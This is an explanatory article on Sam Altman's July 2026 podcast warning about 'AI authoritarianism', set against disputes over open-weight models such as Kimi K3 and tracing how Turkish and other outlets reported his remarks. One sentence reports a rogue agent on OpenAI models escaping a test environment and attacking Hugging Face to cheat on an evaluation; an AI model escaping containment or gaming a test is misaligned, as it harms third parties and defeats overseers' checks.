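# Sam Altman's July 2026 warning of "AI authoritarianism"

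## Background: OpenAI, the podcast and the dispute of July 2026

In an interview released on 25 July 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that one of the AI risks that worried him most was a small group of people or companies using the technology to take control of the world. He called this "AI authoritarianism" and proposed to prevent it by making AI abundant, cheap and available to everyone. The heads of the largest American AI companies were then arguing publicly about who should have the most powerful models, and OpenAI had a stake in the answer.

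OpenAI develops AI models and sells access to them, most visibly through the chatbot ChatGPT. Altman co-founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and has been its chief executive since 2019. Earlier, he ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in startups. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was vice president of research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that the company's principle is that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril". In *Anthropic's lonely island*, Axios (2026) described the company as heading for a stock-market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars.

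Both companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In July 2026 these included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, suggested a working test in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it passed certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and the testers would update the set as models improved.

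### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers adjust these numbers during training until the model gives good answers. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, while the developer of a closed model keeps it and handles outsiders' requests on computers it controls.

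Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, so a hospital, for example, can download it as a file of 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Under the licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository, the hospital may run, copy and modify the model free of charge, and even sell copies. It can retrain the model on its own records without sending them to anyone, and Moonshot cannot turn off the hospital's copy. The licence places two conditions on big companies. A business that sells direct use of models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition covers purely internal use, such as the hospital's.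 Willison gave Moonshot credit for calling the model "open weight" rather than "open source", which is a stronger term.

If the hospital subscribes to Claude Fable 5 instead, its staff can ask the model questions and connect it to their own software. They cannot copy the model, examine its weights, remove Anthropic's safeguards or keep using it if Anthropic stops the service. Anthropic had recently suspended Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, as Nolan (2026) recounted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

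### Access and control

Those subscribers could use AI but had no control over how its developer built it, what it cost, what it would refuse to do or when it would disappear. A company can give a billion people access to a model and still make all of those decisions itself. The business blog Serious Insights made this objection to Meta's plans for AI assistants in *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future*, arguing that people do not control AI just because one of the world's largest platforms supplies them with an assistant.

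Open weights give users some control, though less than the word "open" suggests. The hospital controls its copy of Kimi K3 but has no say in what Moonshot builds next or whether it publishes the next model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, far too large for an ordinary laptop, and the version in Dell's catalogue comes with a data-centre server. Most individuals therefore can't run the model, even though they are legally allowed to.

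In practice they rent it from a company that can run it. By the time the weights were out, Willison had found seven such providers on one marketplace. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output. Customers who rent an open-weight model still depend on someone else's computers, but they can take the same model to another host if theirs raises its price or closes their account. Moonshot's own customers had reason to value this option. Three days after the launch, the company stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, as Scientific American reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

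Altman's remedy is mainly one of access. How far access alone restrains whoever holds the controls is the main difficulty with it.

### The podcast

Altman gave the warning on *Relentless*, Ti Morse's interview podcast about building companies. Its motto is "Interviewing the greats", and its guests are mostly founders. Many of the guests listed on Morse's page for *Sam Altman - How to Start a Startup* (2026) make physical things, such as drones, rockets and nuclear reactors. The guest before Altman was Isaiah Taylor of the reactor company Valar Atomics, and the one after him was a co-founder of the drone maker Neros.

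Altman's episode lasts 1 hour and 9 minutes. Spotify and an Austrian radio directory's entry for Morse's *Relentless* both date it 25 July 2026, while one press report dates the YouTube release to 26 July. The episode shares its title with a lecture course on start-ups that Altman organised at Stanford University in 2014. Morse's one-sentence description of the episode identifies the guest and does not mention authoritarianism or AI policy.

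### July 2026

Other AI leaders published their views that month as essays, letters and a petition. Axios, in *AI's manifesto war*, set out the dates of the main statements. Kimi K3, the moves against it in Washington and Altman's interview fall among them:

- 14 July: Hassabis proposes a standards body to test frontier models before release.
- 16 July: Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3.
- 20 July: Axios reports that officials in the Trump administration are again looking for ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models.
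- 24 July: Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shares an open letter in defence of open-weight models.
- 25 July: Morse releases the interview with Altman.
- 27 July: Amodei replies to the letter, opposing a ban but asking for mandatory safety tests. Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights the same day.
- 28 July: Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, argues for putting "superintelligence" in everyone's hands.
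- 28 July: Employees of frontier AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for tools that could slow AI development.

Kimi K3 set off much of this dispute because it came so close to the best American models. It was unveiled on 16 July according to Fortune (2026), or 17 July according to Scientific American. Fortune called it the largest open-weight language model available. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Moonshot AI listed K3 at 67.5, against 70.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, K3 scored 93.5, between the other two models. The gap was wider on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a broad test of expert knowledge, where K3 scored 43.5 without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the British and American government institutes that test AI found K3 significantly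 below other frontier models in cybersecurity.

Press accounts also emphasized K3's price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute, in contrast to R1, the inexpensive Chinese model of January 2025. Axios's description of near-frontier performance "at a fraction of the cost", in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), therefore seems too strong. The larger change was that after 27 July anyone with the hardware could keep a copy of the model. Until then, a few American companies had been able to decide who used AI of roughly this quality.

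Some officials in Washington had wanted restrictions on Chinese AI for a while. Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025. This would in effect have cut off American access without a licence. Another idea was to make American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared these plans would harm innovation blocked them, but some of those officials had since left the government, and K3 revived the effort. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, publicly objected that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

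Administration officials then endorsed open weights in general but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. No general ban followed. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that the administration changed course after an outcry from Silicon Valley. The White House's August AI framework left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

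Hassabis had made his proposal two days before K3 appeared. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers, is funded by the industry and operates under federal supervision. The AI equivalent would have independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board, and would get most of its funding from the industry. At first, laboratories would voluntarily submit their frontier models up to 30 days before release, for tests of their capabilities in cyberattacks, biology and other dangerous fields. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. Hassabis wrote that the rules could cover open and closed models from any country, while exempting models below the frontier. He added that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if the danger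 called for one.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea and Altman called it "thoughtful", according to Fortune (2026). But the proposal would create a new gatekeeper, funded largely by the companies whose models it judged. Hassabis proposed to address that worry through the make-up of the board and, eventually, tests that the body would write without the laboratories' help.

The signatories of the 28 July petition wanted the American government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. By automated development they meant AI systems doing the research that produces their successors, which could happen faster than people could follow. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan reported that they appealed to government because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious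 rivals, so the laboratories wanted a neutral party to check that everyone was keeping to the same rules. SiliconANGLE, in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), counted 1,134 names on the first day, and Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), reported 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

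### Spreading or containing

Axios reduced the dispute to whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it. Huang and Zuckerberg favoured spreading it because they feared gatekeepers. If only three or four companies have the best models, they can set terms for everybody else, and a failure at one of them affects all who depend on it. If many organisations have comparable models, a company that abuses its position faces rivals with similar tools, and people defending computer networks are as well equipped as their attackers. The Washington Examiner, in *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), quoted Zuckerberg asking whether superintelligence would be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions".

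Amodei and the petitioners worried more that dangerous abilities would spread faster than anyone could manage them. One person with a sufficiently capable model might do great damage, and wider release gives more such people access. The developer of a closed model can still respond by watching for misuse, tightening the safeguards or cutting a customer off. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that Microsoft published and Huang shared, supports open weights but concedes that released weights are beyond the original developer's control. A company that can cut off a criminal can also cut off a competitor or a critic, so one side sees this power as a safeguard and the other sees it as the danger.

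The camps overlapped. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said his primary concern was authoritarian governments with superior AI, so he too feared concentrated power. Altman was even harder to place. OpenAI sold closed models, but it had signed the letter on open weights the weekend his interview came out. A few days later he told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the pacing petition. Axios reported that he wanted government, not any one company, to control the tools for slowing AI and decide whether to use them.

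## What Altman said in the interview

Most of the conversation was about founding companies. The VC Corner's summary for start-up investors, *Sam Altman Says We're Already Living Inside the Singularity*, lists ten lessons from it, two of which concern who will control AI. Altman also talked about ChatGPT passing a million users on its fifth day, and about touring 28 countries in 35 days after the release of GPT-4, when world leaders were asking whether someone should halt the technology. He explained why he thought Google had failed to make OpenAI irrelevant by 2019. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, thought it looked like a survey interview and would have preferred an hour on one subject in depth.

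The remarks about power are accordingly short. Altman announced no product or policy with them.

### The warning and the question before it

Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," using a common name for the point at which AI surpasses human beings (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The passage begins at about 16 minutes 46 seconds (Küstür, 2026, *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*). By December, Altman was saying "on the eve of the singularity" instead (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

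The VC Corner places his fear about power next to this passage. The fullest press account of that fear is Demir (2026), *OpenAI CEO'su Altman, dünyada "yapay zeka otoriterliği" oluşmasından korktuğunu söyledi*, written in Turkish by a reporter for the state-run news agency Anadolu. According to Demir, Altman said that large uncertainties remained, including security problems and the future of jobs, but that one of his greatest fears was "AI authoritarianism". He said it would be very bad if a certain group of people or companies thought they could control the world with AI, and that OpenAI aimed to make the technology extremely widespread, cheap and powerful, and to offer it to everyone.

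The VC Corner ranks the fear higher, as Altman's "top concern", and says a rogue machine is not what worries him. Demir's "one of" is the safer reading because Altman also mentioned other dangers. In the week before the episode came out, a rogue agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in an attempt to cheat on an internal evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez cited an outside analyst, Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, who pointed out that the models were still pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI could shut them down.

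In an edited Chinese text of the interview from the technology outlets Zhidx and 36Kr, Altman gives the warning while answering a question about how OpenAI decides which problems to work on. Morse had not asked about politics or the dangers of AI. Altman then goes straight on to the chips, energy, data centres and robotics the company needs.

If more people want to use AI than the available computers can serve, the owner of the computers has to raise the price or choose among customers, and either way someone is left out. Moonshot AI had turned away new subscribers for this reason only days earlier. More computing power reduces the need for rationing, so a company that wants AI to be cheap and available to everyone has a reason to build a lot of it. In the context of Morse's question, the warning also served as a justification for OpenAI's expansion.

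That expansion is too expensive for almost everyone else. Thezvi reported the same week that Nvidia was discussing a $250 billion financial backstop for an OpenAI data-centre project in southern Ohio. The whole project could cost more than $500 billion, of which $350 billion would go on Nvidia's chips. The organisations that did raise such sums would own the machines that everyone else's access depended on.

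Altman does not seem to regard large companies as a danger in themselves. Elsewhere in the interview, according to The VC Corner, he called the joint-stock corporation the most important invention of the Industrial Revolution. It allowed strangers to pool their money and share the risk of unproven technologies, and he connected it with the fall in extreme poverty over the past century. He objected to what a few companies might do with AI, but accounts differ on what he said about this.

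### Thinking they can, or deciding they should

Demir translated and condensed the key sentence, and The VC Corner paraphrased it in English. *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Cypriot news site Politis, drew on Business Insider and gave a third version.

| Account | Who the few are | What Altman fears |
|---|---|---|
| Demir | A certain group of people or companies | They think they can control the world with AI |
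| The VC Corner | A small number of companies or people | They decide they should control the outcome for everyone else |
| Politis | A single company | It ends up controlling the power of AI |

People who think they can control the world may be overestimating their own strength, and Demir's verb, *sanmak*, often implies that a belief is mistaken. On this reading, the danger is ambition, and an obvious response is to make sure that ambitious people fail, for instance by giving many others equally good tools.

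People who decide that they *should* control the outcome are making a judgement about responsibility. They could reach it without wanting to rule anybody, if they sincerely believed that AI was too dangerous for the public to handle. The warning would then apply to them as much as to would-be dictators, and it would cover a laboratory that withheld its best model from the public for safety reasons.

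The second reading fits the rest of the interview better. Altman went on to criticise trading liberty for safety, which makes more sense as a reply to people who wanted to restrict AI for the public's protection than to people who simply wanted power. The VC Corner's writer also worked from the English recording. Demir put only the words for controlling the world in quotation marks, so the verb "think" may be the reporter's own, and the Turkish suffix for "can" also expresses permission. "Decide they should" is therefore the likelier sense, but it is not a confirmed quotation, because The VC Corner was also paraphrasing, in the emphatic style of a list of business tips.

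Politis refers to a single dominant company, while Demir and The VC Corner both have the plural. Because Politis was also working at second hand, Altman most probably meant a few companies or people rather than a single monopolist. The difference matters because a couple of strong rivals would do a lot to reduce the fear of one dominant company. They would do much less against a handful of companies that jointly set the terms for everyone, because the rivals would be part of that handful.

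### Liberty, safety and "very frightening" visions

According to The VC Corner, Altman said that trading liberty for safety had always been a loss in the long term. Politis attributed the same claim to him in slightly different words, along with the aim of putting the technology in citizens' hands. The Politis article does not mention *Relentless*, and it introduces the remarks right after a sentence about the open-weights letter, which makes them look like a comment on the letter. The VC Corner's summary attributes the claim about liberty to the podcast.

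Both articles appeared in July, so their source cannot be Altman's interview with the podcaster David Senra, which took place on 23 August. The two interviews are easy to confuse because Altman returned to the subject with Senra. In SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he tells Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". The phrase "AI authoritarianism or liberty" does not appear in Demir's article, in Politis or in The VC Corner's summary. They support a looser contrast, in which Altman feared control by a few, thought that giving up liberty for protection always ended badly, and offered wide access as the alternative.

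Altman's historical claim about trading liberty for safety uses the word "every", so a single trade that paid off would refute it. Speed limits and quarantine during an epidemic are plausible candidates. Neither The VC Corner nor Politis reports an example that supports the claim. Altman probably did not mean it literally. According to an account that thezvi reproduced, at the Capitol a few days later he was open to mandatory testing of models before release, although he said that the "right version matters a lot", and he thought independent federal auditing made sense. Both measures would limit a developer's freedom for the sake of safety.

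Altman's argument would be nearly as strong if he claimed only that people who receive exceptional powers in the name of safety tend to keep them after the danger has passed. That would be a reason to distrust a company that asked to be AI's guardian, but not to condemn every safety rule.

Altman also said, in Demir's account, that some other companies' visions for AI were "very frightening" and that he would work to prevent them from coming true. Demir does not name the companies. Anthropic is the obvious guess, since Politis described it as an advocate of stricter oversight and the only frontier laboratory that had neither signed nor publicly backed the open-weights letter. But the plural suggests that Altman meant more than one company, and he may have been thinking of something other than their release policies.

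### The genie

Altman said of AI, "We are close to creating a genie that can grant any wish," according to thezvi, who cites a post by the policy commentator Peter Wildeford. Demir reports that Altman was talking about a marketing problem facing OpenAI and the whole AI industry, namely what to tell the public about such a technology. Without that context, the quote reads as a boast about what OpenAI can build.

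In Demir's version, Altman suggested that the industry should first explain that it was close to creating the genie. It should then promise that "our" first wishes would bring great benefit to humanity, and that the world would become a place where many more people had many more wishes. The second promise expresses the remedy for AI authoritarianism, which is that AI must not serve only its makers.

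The VC Corner divides the genie image into four stages. In the first, AI is close to granting enormous requests. In the second, the first requests have to benefit humanity broadly. In the third, the range of possible requests is vast. In the last, someone makes a wish, the genie grants it, and the person is left unsure what has been let loose. The third stage loses part of the idea of "many more people with many more wishes", because a genie with a single owner could also have a vast range of wishes to grant.

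Altman's example of that last stage was mathematics, where a model had solved a decades-old open problem within days. He expected most occupations to adapt better than people feared, but treated mathematics as an exception because AI's ability had arrived faster than the field could absorb it. So he presented the genie as a mixed blessing, since even a wish granted exactly as intended can upset the people whose work it replaces.

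Thezvi responded sarcastically that the first thing any clever person in a genie story does is wish for more wishes, and that such stories tend to turn out badly because the genie takes the request too literally. Thezvi doubts that the genie will do what anybody meant, while Altman's warning is about who gets to make the wishes. Handing out more wishes would not solve thezvi's problem and could make it worse, since more people would be giving instructions to a system that misinterprets them.

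In Demir's wording, the first wishes are "ours", so a small group makes some wishes on humanity's behalf, and judges for itself what counts as a benefit, before the wishes spread to everyone. Altman presumably meant this as reassurance, but it also describes a few people at an AI company making an early and perhaps irreversible choice for everybody else.

### The argument in steps

Altman did not set out a formal argument, but his remarks fit together as one:

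1. AI is becoming powerful enough that a small group in control of it could control much of what happens to everyone else.
2. Some people or companies may think that they can take such control, or decide that they should.
3. This would be very bad even if they did it to keep people safe, because giving up liberty for safety has always proved a loss in the long run.
4. Power over the future will lie either with a few or with people in general.
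5. *Unstated:* if a great many people can use powerful AI cheaply, no small group can control everyone else.
6. AI can become that cheap and widespread only if someone builds far more chips, power supply and data centres.
7. Therefore OpenAI should build them, and should make AI as abundant and cheap as possible and offer it to everyone.

Three months before the interview, Altman (2026) explicitly presented a similar choice in *Our principles*, between a future in which a few people hold power and one in which people in general do. This choice leaves out the case in between, familiar from closed models, in which many people have access to AI but only a few control it.

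The unstated step is meant to close this gap, and nearly everything else depends on it. One argument for it is that people with good tools are harder to dominate than people without them. *Our principles* expresses the hope behind it, that AI will give people "more capability and agency" and let them do things that dwarf what steam engines or electricity made possible. A citizen with a capable assistant could easily check an official claim, start a competing business or organise opposition. But the assistant may run on a computer owned by the company the citizen wants to resist, and the company may keep a better model for itself. Whether wide access would prevent control in practice depends on such details, and on evidence from outside the interview.

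One line in Demir's report suggests that Altman may have relied less on this step than the rest of his remarks imply. According to Demir, Altman said that wider access would greatly increase people's welfare, *provided that* the authoritarianism in question did not arise. The proviso would be unnecessary if wide access were enough to prevent authoritarianism. As worded, the benefits of access depend on avoiding authoritarianism, which something else would have to ensure. The line is a reporter's paraphrase in translation, so it is weak evidence of Altman's view, but the position it describes is more cautious and easier to defend.

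Even if abundance is the right remedy, the conclusion that a company already at the frontier should supply it also requires some assurance that OpenAI would not use its new data centres, and the customers who depended on them, to become one of the few.

### What Altman left open

Altman did not say how to identify the few "people or companies" he had in mind. The phrase could describe a monopoly, an informal cartel of three laboratories, the founders of one firm or a billionaire with a controlling share. The remedies would differ, since competition law might deal with a cartel but would do little about a founder who controlled a company's board.

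He also did not say whether governments counted. All three versions of the key sentence mention companies, and two also mention people, which could include a ruling party or a group of officials. Leaving out states would be a large omission, since they can seize data centres, block exports and compel companies to cooperate. In earlier years, Altman had mostly used such language about governments.

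Altman's remarks suggest, without arguing the point, that OpenAI would not be among the few. He spoke of other companies' frightening visions and described OpenAI's aim as spreading the technology. Politis noted that OpenAI keeps its models closed, which fits poorly with that aim. A company that sincerely intends to serve everyone still has the power to stop, and its intention may not survive a change of leadership, a financial crisis or a government order.

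Altman also did not explain what would stop a group already close to taking control. Abundance is a long-term programme that depends on construction, electricity and falling prices, while a company with a large lead might need only months to exploit that lead. He promised to work against the visions that frightened him, but he did not commit to a maximum price, a date for releasing model weights, a limit on what OpenAI may keep for its own use, or an outside body that could overrule the company.

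## How the press reported it, especially in Turkey

Almost every Turkish account of Altman's remarks seems to go back to one short article, which Demir filed from Ankara for the state-run Anadolu Agency on 27 July, two days after the podcast episode came out. Anadolu supplies its reports, known as wire stories, to subscribing newspapers, broadcasters and websites, which reprint them with little or no change. An editor can put one online within minutes, without hearing the interview or knowing any English.

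### The wire story

Demir's headline is that Altman fears the worldwide rise of "yapay zeka otoriterliği", or AI authoritarianism. The first sentence begins with the genie that can grant any wish, then moves to his fear that the technology will create "authoritarianism" instead of benefiting humanity and being widely accessible. These are the interview's two most quotable ideas, and an editor could base a new headline on either.

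Demir reduced the interview to eight paragraphs, none of which mentions start-ups. Altman's statement that "we" are already in the singularity is hard to recognise in them, and the Turkish word for singularity, *tekillik*, does not appear. Demir writes that AI has gone beyond imitating humans and can now develop unpredictably, and that this was a wild dream ten years ago. Fortune (2026) puts Altman recalling that superintelligence felt like a distant dream a decade ago just before the line about the singularity, so both reporters were probably using the same passage.

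Demir wrote that Altman had made the remarks on "a podcast programme" but did not name *Relentless* or its host, so Turkish readers had no easy way to find the recording and check the wording of the warning.

The article also leaves out the dispute over open-weight models. It does not mention Kimi K3, the open letter OpenAI had just signed, or that OpenAI keeps its own best models closed. Demir did report that some other companies' visions frightened Altman. But without the background, the warning sounds like a detached expert's worry, even though Altman ran a company that was competing with those others and arguing with some of them over policy that same week.

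Demir may not be responsible for all of these omissions. According to a note at the foot of the page, Anadolu's website carries summaries of the stories that subscribers receive through the agency's news-flow system. The subscribers' version may have named the podcast or described the dispute. A reprint on another site, signed "aa", contains only the paragraphs in the web version. This is weak evidence that the subscribers' version omitted those details too, since the other site could have copied the web page.

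### Six outlets and one report

At least six other Turkish outlets ran the story, which makes seven with Anadolu. Four of the six used the agency's own sentences:

- TRT Haber, the news service of the state broadcaster, published Demir's headline and opening sentence word for word, but filed the story under world news, whereas Anadolu had put it under science and technology.
- Risale Haber's *OpenAI CEO'su Altman, 'yapay zeka otoriterliği'nden korktuğunu söyledi*, on a religious news site, is the reprint signed "aa". It shortens the opening sentence, puts some passages in bold and leaves the other seven paragraphs as they were.
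- Mynet's *ChatGPT'nin patronu açıkladı* (2026), on a web portal, lists "AA" as the author and keeps the agency's opening sentence under a new headline about the genie.
- Yeni Akit's *Artık yapay zekâ şirketleri bile endişe ediyor! ‘Otoriterlik’ korkusu* (2026), from a conservative daily, also credits the agency, but has its own headline and an extra first sentence.

The other two outlets reworded the story. Haberler's *OpenAI CEO'su* (2026) has a headline about the genie, but its web address still contains the first words of Anadolu's headline, which someone at the site probably replaced. Kaya (2026) rewrote both the headline and the summary for *ChatGPT'nin patronu 'en büyük korkularımdan biri' diyerek açıkladı*, published under a personal byline in the business daily Dünya. Kaya's summary still includes the phase in which AI stops merely imitating people and develops unpredictably. Two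 reporters listening separately to Altman talk about the singularity are unlikely to have both paraphrased him that way.

The publication times also suggest a common source. Haberler published its version at 12:19 on 27 July, Yeni Akit at 12:37 and Dünya at 12:38. Mynet followed at 16:14, and Risale Haber at 9:11 the next morning. The first three newsrooms are unlikely to have found a two-day-old American business podcast independently within nineteen minutes of one another.

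The six outlets' headlines, summaries and opening sentences gave no facts about the interview that were missing from Demir's article. Only Yeni Akit added any comment in those parts, and it was one sentence long. An eighth Turkish article, by Küstür, has a headline about the singularity instead and gives the minute and second at which the passage begins, which suggests that somebody had consulted the recording. The eight articles therefore probably come from two pieces of reporting.

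### What changed in the copying

Yeni Akit says in its headline that even AI companies are now worried, and it adds a sentence claiming that the point AI has reached has begun to frighten them. This opening misrepresents Altman by suggesting that the technology itself alarmed him. In the agency's text, he fears what certain people or companies might do with AI, and he expects its progress to have "very positive" results for the world.

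Kaya's summary also makes AI the ruler, instead of the people and companies using it. Demir had described a group of people or companies that believed they could control the world with AI. Kaya describes a fear that AI, in the hands of certain people and companies, will turn into an authoritarian force that controls the world.

Some of the coverage also obscures who is making the genie. In Demir's closing quotation, Altman says that "we", the AI industry, are close to creating it. Kaya credits humanity instead, and Haberler's summary says AI itself is close to being able to grant every wish. These are ordinary ways to shorten a sentence, but they make it harder to see that a few companies are building AI, and Altman's warning is about who controls it.

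Risale Haber instead cut the genie from the opening sentence, leaving only the fear of authoritarianism and the hope of wide access. The Turkish word for a genie, *cin*, is also the word for the jinn of Islamic belief, so a religious site may have found the image awkward. That is a guess, and the editor may only have wanted a shorter introduction, since the site kept the genie in the last paragraph, in bold.

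Accordingly, Anadolu, TRT Haber, Risale Haber and Yeni Akit featured authoritarianism in their headlines, while Mynet and Haberler featured the genie. Kaya's headline mentions "one of my greatest fears" without revealing what it is.

### The same interview in other languages

The Spanish service of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had covered the interview about eleven hours before the earliest of the timed Turkish copies. RT en Español's *Un genio que concede cualquier deseo* (2026) presents the genie as a promise in its headline, and its summary says it will be exciting to discover what the technology can do when guided by human preferences and values. Neither mentions authoritarianism. The Bolivian site eju.tv then republished the story as *«Un genio que concede cualquier deseo»* (2026), crediting RT and keeping its headline and summary. A state-run news organisation therefore supplied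 copy to other outlets in Spanish as well as in Turkish, but the Spanish copy emphasised the technology's promise rather than the fear presented to Turkish readers.

Fortune published its article on the evening of 27 July, New York time, about thirteen hours after Haberler's. Fortune led with the singularity and named *Relentless*, so its readers could find the interview.

Politis, the Cypriot site that drew on Business Insider, came closest to Anadolu in subject because it also led with the fear of control, but it treated the story very differently. It noted near the top that OpenAI keeps its models closed, then covered Kimi K3, the American officials who wanted to restrict Chinese models, and the investors and founders who objected. It also said that American export controls help determine who can obtain the most advanced chips, and so who can build frontier AI. Politis thus presented a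 government as a gatekeeper, a role that Altman's phrase "people or companies" does not clearly cover.

Politis credited Business Insider only with "information", so the background could have come from either newsroom. A later Chinese article makes Business Insider the more likely source. On 24 August, *奥特曼：担心AI落入少数强权之手 有些人过于紧张* (2026), published on the large news portal 凤凰网, relayed Business Insider's report on Altman's interview with David Senra. It too presents the fear of control by a few alongside the open-weights letter, Anthropic's refusal to sign it and the fact that OpenAI has not opened its frontier models. In OpenAI's favour, it adds that the company released two smaller open-weight models in 2025, which Politis did not mention.

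In China, the technology outlets Zhidx and 36Kr led with start-ups and working hours. Their versions represented the whole conversation more fairly than any others, because their edited text keeps the warning in its place among Altman's answers.

| Version | What it leads with | How the warning appears | Background supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anadolu, by Demir | Fear of "AI authoritarianism" in the headline, the genie in the first sentence | As one of Altman's greatest fears, voiced on an unnamed podcast | Other companies' "very frightening" visions; nothing on open weights or OpenAI's closed models |
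| Business Insider, as summarised by Politis | Fear that a single company will control AI's power | As a remark that carries extra weight because OpenAI's own models are closed | Kimi K3, the open-weights letter, Anthropic's absence from it, chip export controls |
| Zhidx and 36Kr | Start-ups and working hours | Inside an answer about how OpenAI chooses its problems | The surrounding conversation, including chips, energy and data centres |

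Another Chinese outlet, the financial site 华尔街见闻, ran a short item headlined *AI将变成阿拉丁神灯，但别让少数人替你许愿* ("AI will become Aladdin's lamp, but don't let a few people make your wishes for you"). No Turkish headline combined the two images so neatly. The Chinese item's summary has Altman opposing a few people who would monopolise control of the future *in the name of safety*. This supports the reading in which the few act out of caution, but the summary is an editor's, so it does not establish Altman's exact words.

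At the other extreme, the games site 3DM left out the fear of authoritarianism altogether. 3DM's *奥特曼惊人预言：AI将像“神灯精灵”一样实现人类愿望* (2026), compiled from the English-language site tech4gamers, explains that the genie is only a metaphor for highly intelligent AI, and leaves open whether anyone will build one. It calls the idea of a wish-granting machine odd and even slightly "dystopian", but doesn't mention the possibility that a few people might own it.

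Chinese outlets gave the fear of control much more prominence a month later, after the Senra interview. Hours after the portal's article, a technology news site ran 钛媒体's *OpenAI奥尔特曼：担心AI或被少数人控制，甚至摆脱人类控制*, with the same fear in the headline. In both articles, the possible controllers are companies, models and individuals, and the great majority of consumers would lose their say. The articles almost certainly share a source, which the portal identifies as Business Insider. As in Turkey, other outlets repeated the lead that one newsroom had chosen.

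### Why so many Turkish outlets carried it

Most of the Turkish coverage was reprinted from Anadolu, which put the phrase "AI authoritarianism" in a headline. Its subscribers had a finished Turkish text by midday, and several ran it under their own headlines. No other outlet needed to consider the interview important enough to assign a reporter, so the number of articles is poor evidence of how much Turkish editors, let alone readers, cared about concentrated control of AI.

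The Turkish coverage can also look heavier than it was. Demir's phrase is unusual, so a search for it easily finds the copies, while reports in other languages are spread across searches for "singularity" and "genie". The seven outlets are a small part of the Turkish press, and most of them repeated one article.

Turkish editors already had some interest in Altman. In September, TRT Haber's *OpenAI yöneticisi Sam Altman* reported his view that the world was right to be afraid of AI and should have more faith that the companies would do the right thing. Haberler's *Open AI'ın patronu Altman* (2026) carried the same remarks. Neither story concerned "AI authoritarianism", so at least two of the seven outlets would run a statement by Altman about AI's dangers even without that phrase. In July, Mynet and Dünya both called him "ChatGPT's boss" in their headlines, presumably because they expected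 readers to recognise the chatbot more readily than the man or his company.

The outlets that kept "authoritarianism" in their headlines may have done so simply because the agency had already written the headline. Editors may also have expected the word to catch the eye because it is loaded in arguments about Turkey's own government, but this is only a guess, and the headlines give it mixed support. Mynet and Haberler both left the word out and used the genie instead, which is odd if authoritarianism was the attraction. The outlets that kept it include the state broadcaster and a conservative daily, neither of which is an obvious source of veiled comment on the government.

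## Restricted releases: Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6

By the time Altman's interview came out, Anthropic had spent more than three months choosing who could use its most capable models. OpenAI had recently limited its newest model to about twenty companies for thirteen days. Both companies cited security, but Anthropic drew up its own list and OpenAI acted at the US government's request.

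### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said in the same post that it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model would go to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

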